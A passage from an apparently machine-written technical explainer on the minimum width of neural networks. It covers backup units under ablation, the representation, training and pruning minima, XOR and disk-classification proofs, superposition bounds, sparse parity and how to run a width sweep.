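Like the copies in the six-neuron layer, a duplicate contributes in the intact network, but the smallest sufficient set need not include it.

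A backup unit that activates only after another unit is removed does not contribute to the intact network's answer on that input. But it raises the number of units we must remove to stop the behaviour, and it may replace the original unit in a set of units sufficient for the task.

If a unit lowers the score of the correct answer, and lowers it less after another unit is ablated, it isn't a spare copy and doesn't add to the number of units that can do the task. It still counts as a contributor, with a negative sign, because it affects the intact network's output. A circuit that leaves it out may do the task better than the full network. Compensation from normalization doesn't raise any of these counts, because no unit has taken over the ablated unit's role.

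When counting spare copies, it matters more whether a unit supports the right answer once the original signal is gone than whether it responds linearly or like a switch. In the dose law, the sign of $\text{own}_r$ shows whether a unit does this. In the values that Ahmad and colleagues report, it was negative for about 33 of the 52 counterweights, so these still opposed the right verdict with the core signal removed. The other 19 or so supported it, many of them very little. For GPT-2's backup heads, too, a negative slope alone does not show whether they support the right answer. Gong and colleagues tested this more directly by ablating the name movers and then the backup heads, and their results suggest that the backup heads do supply part of the answer.

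## The smallest network that can do a task

Knowing how many units a trained network can lose doesn't settle how many the task requires. A network with different weights might need fewer. Researchers use the word "minimum" for three different numbers:

- the fewest hidden units for which some setting of the weights does the task, even if training would never find it (the representation minimum)
- the fewest with which training reliably finds such a setting (the training minimum)
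- the fewest that we can keep from a larger trained network without changing their weights (the pruning minimum)

The representation minimum is never larger than the training minimum or the pruning minimum, because any small network produced by training or pruning shows that a network of that size can do the task. This holds even if the removed units are fixed at their average activations, since those constants can be folded into the next layer's biases. Either the training minimum or the pruning minimum can be the larger of the two, because a small network may fail to learn the task and a large one may spread it over more units than necessary.

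### Two hidden units for exclusive or

The exclusive or (XOR) of two bits is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Two hidden ReLU units can compute it:

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$$

| Inputs | $x_1+x_2$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

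One hidden unit is not enough. Its activation depends on the inputs only through the weighted sum $z=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and ReLU never decreases as its input increases. So as $z$ rises, the output either never falls or never rises. If it never falls, $w_1$ and $w_2$ must both be greater than 0 and greater than $w_1+w_2$, because the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) need a higher output than (0, 0) and (1, 1). But $w_1>w_1+w_2$ means that $w_2$ is negative, which contradicts $w_2>0$. If the output never rises, the inequalities reverse and lead to the same kind of contradiction.

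This proof works for any monotonic activation function, including tanh. A single hidden unit could compute XOR as $|x_1-x_2|$ if its activation function were the absolute value. A single ReLU unit would also be enough if the inputs were connected directly to the output as well, because $x_1+x_2-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ equals XOR for all four inputs. The minimum width therefore depends on the architecture as well as the task.

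XOR also shows how pruning can stop above the representation minimum. Suppose training produced the network

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$$

The network answers all four inputs correctly, and it fails if we remove any one or two of its three hidden units. Its pruning minimum is three. Two units can do the task, but to get down to two we would have to merge the units for $x_1$ and $x_2$, which changes the weights.

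### When a network is minimal

Wurm calls a network minimal if no network with fewer nodes computes the same function. A network can fail to be minimal even if every unit in it is necessary. In Wurm's earlier example, the two identical units that cancel each other are each necessary, but removing both does not change the function.

A stricter condition is that removing any set of hidden units must change the function. The cancelling pair fails this condition. But a network can meet it and still be larger than necessary. For example, the two units that together compute $x$ meet it, but a direct connection could replace them.

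Checking whether a network is minimal is hard in general. To show that it isn't, we have to find a smaller network and show that the two agree on every possible input. For ReLU networks, even checking whether two given networks agree on every input is co-NP-complete, so no known method is always fast. Wurm leaves open exactly how hard it is to check minimality.

For networks with one hidden layer of tanh units and a single output, there is a simple test. Ho and Dinh (2021), in *Searching for Minimal Optimal Neural Networks*, use a result that Sussmann proved in 1992. Such a network is minimal if and only if it meets three conditions:

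- every hidden unit has at least one nonzero incoming weight
- every hidden unit has a nonzero outgoing weight
- no two hidden units have the same incoming weights and bias, or the same ones with every sign reversed

In a tanh network, a unit without incoming weights is constant, and one without an outgoing weight has no effect. We can merge two units if their incoming weights and biases are equal or differ only in sign, because $\tanh(-z)=-\tanh(z)$. Checking for these cases is not enough in a ReLU network. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$ have incoming weights of different sizes, but we can still merge them because $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$.

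Ho and Dinh also prove that we can recover the right number of hidden units by starting with too many. Their method adds a penalty on each unit's weights as a group:

$$\lambda\sum_i \lVert w_i\rVert$$

Here $w_i$ is the vector of unit $i$'s incoming weights, outgoing weight and bias. The penalty tends to set some of these vectors entirely to zero, and it is higher when several copies of a unit do the work of one. For example, a unit whose incoming weights and bias have length 3 and whose outgoing weight is 4 adds $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$ to the penalty. Two copies with outgoing weights of 2 produce the same output but add $2\sqrt{3^2+2^2}\approx7.2$. A second fit puts a heavier penalty on units whose vectors came out small in the first. As the amount of data grows, the probability of ending with exactly the right number of units approaches 1.

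The theorem assumes that a small tanh network generated the data, with random noise added, so there is a correct number of units to find. It also assumes that fitting finds the best possible weights, which ordinary training may not do.

A network is minimal in this sense if no smaller one computes the same function, but a task often specifies much less than a whole function. The three-unit XOR network needs all three units to compute its function over the real numbers, because the output bends along three different lines and two ReLU units in one layer can produce bends along only two. The XOR task specifies the output at only four points, so two units are enough.

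### How many features a layer can compute

A trained network computes many features at once, and superposition lets it represent more features than it has neurons. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) studied whether a network can also compute more new features than it has neurons. In their main example, each of $m'$ output features is the AND of two of $m$ input features, and only a few input features are on at a time.

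Their lower bound comes from counting. There are $N=m(m-1)/2$ pairs of inputs, so the number of ordered lists of $m'$ different ANDs is

$$N(N-1)\cdots(N-m'+1)$$

An architecture that can compute any of these lists needs a different setting of its parameters for each one, so its parameters must contain at least as many bits as the base-2 logarithm of this product. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 ANDs, that is about 18,900 bits, or about 2,400 weights of 8 bits each. A weight matrix that connects $n$ neurons to $n$ neurons has $n^2$ weights, so if we ignore biases, a network with one such matrix needs at least 49 neurons per layer. A network with four such matrices needs at least 25.

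In general, a network with a fixed number of layers and of bits per weight needs at least on the order of $\sqrt{m'\log m'}$ neurons. This bound holds for any activation function, and a version of it holds for networks that sometimes make mistakes. Adler and Shavit also construct networks that compute the ANDs without error using about $\sqrt{m'}\,\log m'$ neurons, which is close to the lower bound.

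Doubling the number of neurons therefore allows almost four times as many computed features. Merely representing $m'$ features takes far fewer neurons, on the order of $\log m'$. For a million features, the base-2 logarithm is about 20 and the square root is 1,000. These formulas leave out constant factors, so they describe how the minimum grows, not its value for a particular network.

Also, the lower bound is for an architecture that can compute every list of ANDs. A particular list with a regular pattern may need far fewer parameters, and so fewer neurons, so the bound is little help in estimating the minimum for one task, such as verb agreement.

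The number of neurons needed also depends on which parts of the network are in superposition. An earlier construction by Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni used fewer neurons than the bound allows, because it put only the intermediate neurons in superposition. Each input and output had its own neuron, and the connections to those neurons added parameters. A later construction by the same researchers and Chan accepts inputs in superposition but needs about $m'^{2/3}$ neurons, before logarithmic factors. For a million features, that is 10,000 neurons, compared with 1,000 from Adler and Shavit's formula, also before logarithmic factors.

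The width needed to represent features also depends on how later layers read them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews theoretical models in which a single linear map has to recover every combination of active features. The width required grows nearly quadratically with the number of features active at once. A decoder that searches for the smallest set of features that explains the activations can succeed with a width roughly proportional to that number, apart from a logarithmic factor.

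Trained networks may not come near these limits. *Compressed Computation* (2025) reports that a toy network trained to compute the AND of every pair of inputs did not approach them. The network was short of neurons but had plenty of parameters. But Adler and Shavit report that later work found one of their techniques in small networks trained in the ordinary way. The technique sends inputs through shared channels, each dedicated to particular outputs.

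### Training networks of different widths

The simplest way to look for a training minimum is to train networks of several widths from scratch. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, does this for a network that has to separate points in a disk from points in a ring around it. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and each width had five random starts, or seeds:

| Hidden units | Worst seed | Best seed | Average accuracy |
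|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.8% | 73.3% | 72.0% |
| 2 | 67.5% | 95.8% | 89.5% |
| 3 | 72.5% | 100% | 89.5% |
| 4, 6, 8 or 16 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Two and three units have the same average accuracy, but at least one seed reached 100% with three units and none did with two. A geometric argument shows that this difference is not chance. Suppose the network gives the disk a high output and the ring a low one. Along a straight line out of the disk, each hidden unit's contribution to the output never falls if the line's direction lies in a certain half-circle. Any two half-circles share at least one direction. With two units, the output therefore never falls in that shared direction, and the network gives any ring points there the same label as the disk. With three units that point 120 degrees apart, the three half-circles share no direction. If the disk has the low output, the same argument applies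 with "never rises" in place of "never falls".

A network therefore needs at least three units to represent a complete ring, and in this experiment it appears to need at least four to learn one through training. According to the book's preface, an AI model wrote most of the text, so the accuracies deserve an independent check, though they are consistent with the geometry.

Dixit and colleagues found that five hidden neurons were enough for their digit classifiers to exceed 90% accuracy, but they describe about 50 as just sufficient for the best performance.

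Five neurons are probably too few for the best performance because it is hard to compute suitable activations from the pixels in a single step. In principle, the output layer could identify all ten digits from just two hidden neurons, if their activations placed the digits at ten points around a circle.

Pruning in the same study gave a number similar to the training minimum. In an unregularized layer of 200 neurons, the 40 with the highest contributions were enough for nearly full accuracy. Forty was a chosen cutoff, so the pruning minimum could be lower. The critical chunk size that Doimo and colleagues measured is also only an upper limit on the pruning minimum, because a well-chosen set can be smaller than a random one.

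The number of hidden units a task requires can grow slowly as the input gets larger. In *Efficient Probabilistic Inference in Generic Neural Networks Trained with Non-Probabilistic Feedback*, Orhan and Ma (2017) trained small networks on tasks from the psychology of perception, such as combining two noisy cues about the same quantity by giving more weight to the more reliable one. The inputs were the responses of simulated sensory neurons. For each number of input neurons, they found the smallest number of hidden units that came within 10% of the best possible performance, or within 15% for a visual search task.

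In every task, the number of hidden units needed grew more slowly than the number of inputs. For sorting stimuli into two categories, it was roughly constant. It grew fastest in a task that converts between coordinate systems, where it rose approximately as the number of inputs to the power 0.56. At that rate, ten times as many inputs would require about 3.6 times as many hidden units.

Orhan and Ma explain this by pointing out that the right answer is usually a smooth function of a few weighted sums of the many inputs. Earlier hand-designed networks for most of these tasks needed a number of hidden units at least proportional to the square of the number of inputs. The best network for a task may therefore be much smaller than one a person would design.

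Training the hidden units was important to this result. When Orhan and Ma left the incoming weights at random values and trained only the output weights, networks of the same size did much worse. They cite a theoretical result that the error falls as $1/n$ for $n$ trained hidden units but only as $1/n^{2/d}$ for fixed ones, where $d$ is the dimension of the problem. By these formulas, halving the error takes twice as many units if they are trained, but 1,024 times as many if they are fixed and $d=20$.

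### Why training needs spare width

Extra units increase the chance that training starts near a solution. In the disk problem, three hidden units can enclose the disk if they do not all point into the same half of the plane. If $n$ units start in random directions, the probability of this is

$$1-\frac{n}{2^{n-1}}$$

which is 25% for three units, 50% for four, 94% for eight and over 99.9% for sixteen. These are not success rates for training, because they ignore the outgoing weights and because training can turn a unit round. But a unit that starts in a poor position may be unable to move to a better one, and spare units make it less important that every unit does.

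Spare units help only if they differ from one another. Birchfield also trained a network with four hidden units on the disk problem, starting every weight at zero. All four units received the same updates throughout, and accuracy stayed at 50%.

In 2019 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed a related explanation, the lottery ticket hypothesis. They trained a network, removed its smallest weights, reset the others to their initial values and trained it again. The sparse network often did as well as the full one, but did worse if its weights started from new random values. On this view, a large network trains well because it contains many subnetworks, at least one of which is likely to start with suitable weights.

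The initial values do not seem to explain everything, because in larger networks researchers often had to reset the weights to their values from shortly after the start of training. The original method also finds the small network only after training the large one. It removes individual weights, so the sparse network may still use every neuron. Lottery tickets are therefore evidence that a network can train with far fewer connections, but they do not give a minimum width.

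#### Sparse parity

*Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) gives a more exact account for one family of tasks, sparse parity. Each of $D$ inputs is $-1$ or $1$, and the answer is the product of $k$ of them. Once we know which $k$ inputs matter, a tanh network with a number of hidden units proportional to $k$ is enough, however large $D$ is. But the network has to discover which inputs these are, and for $k=3$ and $D=100$ there are 161,700 possible sets.

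Training searches by measuring gradients, which depend on how strongly the answer correlates with functions of each hidden unit's activation. Different parities are uncorrelated, so a single measurement, scaled to a standard size, can have a correlation of at least $\tau$ with at most $1/\tau^2$ of them. If noise hides every correlation below 0.5, each measurement can detect at most four of the 161,700 candidate parities, so covering them all takes over 40,000 measurements. Each hidden unit supplies 100 measurements, one for each incoming weight, so this takes about 400 units. If noise hides only correlations below 0.1, each measurement can detect up to 100 candidates, and about 16 units might be enough.

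This is only a rough version of the argument, but Singh and colleagues prove a bound of the same form. For networks that start with no negative incoming weights, the required width at the start of training is, apart from logarithmic factors and constants that depend on $k$,

$$R\approx D^{\,k-1}\tau^2$$

For networks that may start with negative weights, their lower bound is weaker by a factor of $D$.

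For the width $R$ in this formula, Singh and colleagues use an "effective width" rather than the number of neurons. Effective width is the number of independent directions needed to approximate the activations of all the hidden units. A hundred copies of one unit have an effective width of 1. The spare copies that protect a trained network from damage would therefore not help it learn the solution.

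More data can replace width. Averaging a gradient over $N$ new examples reduces $\tau^2$ in proportion to $1/N$, so the formula becomes

$$N R\approx D^{\,k-1}$$

Halving the effective width then doubles the number of examples required. With precise enough gradients, a network with a number of units proportional to $k$ can learn the task. Sparse parity has no fixed minimum width for training, because a narrower network can succeed if it trains for longer.

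Singh and colleagues tested this with $k=3$ and between 5 and 11 inputs. They added up the effective width over the training steps a network needed to reach a given accuracy, and found that the total grew roughly as $D^2$, as predicted. This support is limited because $D^2$ increases less than fivefold over that range and their method can overestimate effective width. The prediction also assumes that evidence from successive steps adds up almost as if the hidden units did not change.

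In the experiments with ten inputs, networks with greater effective width fit the training examples faster, but as effective width increased, the time to reach good accuracy on new examples first fell and then rose. Singh and colleagues suspect that wide networks fit the training examples by adjusting their output weights, which leaves little error to guide the hidden units towards the right inputs.

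### What a minimum depends on

The accuracy required can greatly change the minimum number of units, as it did in the digit classifiers, where the minimum was 5 neurons in one case and 50 in another. Other experimental choices also affect the minimum, and some can make a task seem to need more units than it does.

Estimates of the training minimum depend on how many random starts are tried. If a network of some width succeeds from only 5% of starts, the chance of seeing at least one success is 23% with five starts and 92% with 50, so the smallest width at which any start succeeds tends to fall as more are tried. Five successes out of five don't show that training is reliable, because a network with a 55% success rate would produce them about one time in 20. To be 95% confident that the success rate is at least 95%, we would need 59 successes in a row.

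A network that misses its target at a given width may need a better learning rate rather than more neurons. On a simple problem with two parameters and noisy gradients, Birchfield compared a constant learning rate with one that shrank during training. The final loss averaged 0.2142 with the constant rate and 0.0025 with the shrinking one. Regularization can also keep a network from reaching its target. One of Birchfield's image classifiers reached 94.6% accuracy on its training images with a penalty on the weights, and 100% without it.

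Depth can reduce the representation minimum dramatically. To find out whether the number of ones among $k$ bits is odd, we can extend the XOR formula. With $s$ for the sum of the bits, the answer is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-2)-\dots$$

This takes one hidden layer with $k$ units. A deeper network can instead fold the range of possible sums in half at each layer. For eight bits, $s$ lies between 0 and 8. Two ReLU units can compute

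$$|s-4|=\mathrm{ReLU}(s-4)+\mathrm{ReLU}(4-s)$$

which lies between 0 and 4 and is odd exactly when $s$ is. Two more units fold this around 2, and the two units of the XOR network then give the answer. For 1,024 bits, ten hidden layers of two units are enough, or 20 units in all, compared with 1,024 in the single layer.

This result also assumes weights set by hand. Training such a deep, narrow network may be much harder, partly because gradients can shrink almost to zero as they are propagated back through many layers. The architecture with the smallest representation minimum can therefore be a poor choice for training.

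### How to run a width sweep

To find the smallest network that can do a task, an experimenter should fix the task, test data, required accuracy, activation function and depth before training, then vary only the width, using small steps near the point where networks begin to fail. The best learning rate may differ between widths, so the experimenter should tune it separately for each one and check it with new seeds. Training each width for several lengths of time can show whether a failure comes from too few units or too little training.

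The main result to report is the share of seeds that reach the required accuracy at each width. Average accuracy doesn't distinguish a network that cannot do the task from one that sometimes fails to learn it, such as the two-unit and three-unit networks in the disk problem. If any seed reaches the required accuracy at a given width, the representation minimum is at most that width, but no number of failures can establish a lower limit without a proof like the ones for XOR and the disk.

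To compare the training and pruning minima, the experimenter also has to prune a wide network without retraining it and apply the same accuracy requirement. Suppose 20 units kept from a trained layer of 200 do the task, but networks with 20 hidden units fail from every random start. Copying the kept units' weights into a 20-unit network, and adding the removed units' average contributions to the next layer's biases, would give a network that works. This would show that 20 units are enough and that training failed to find suitable weights.
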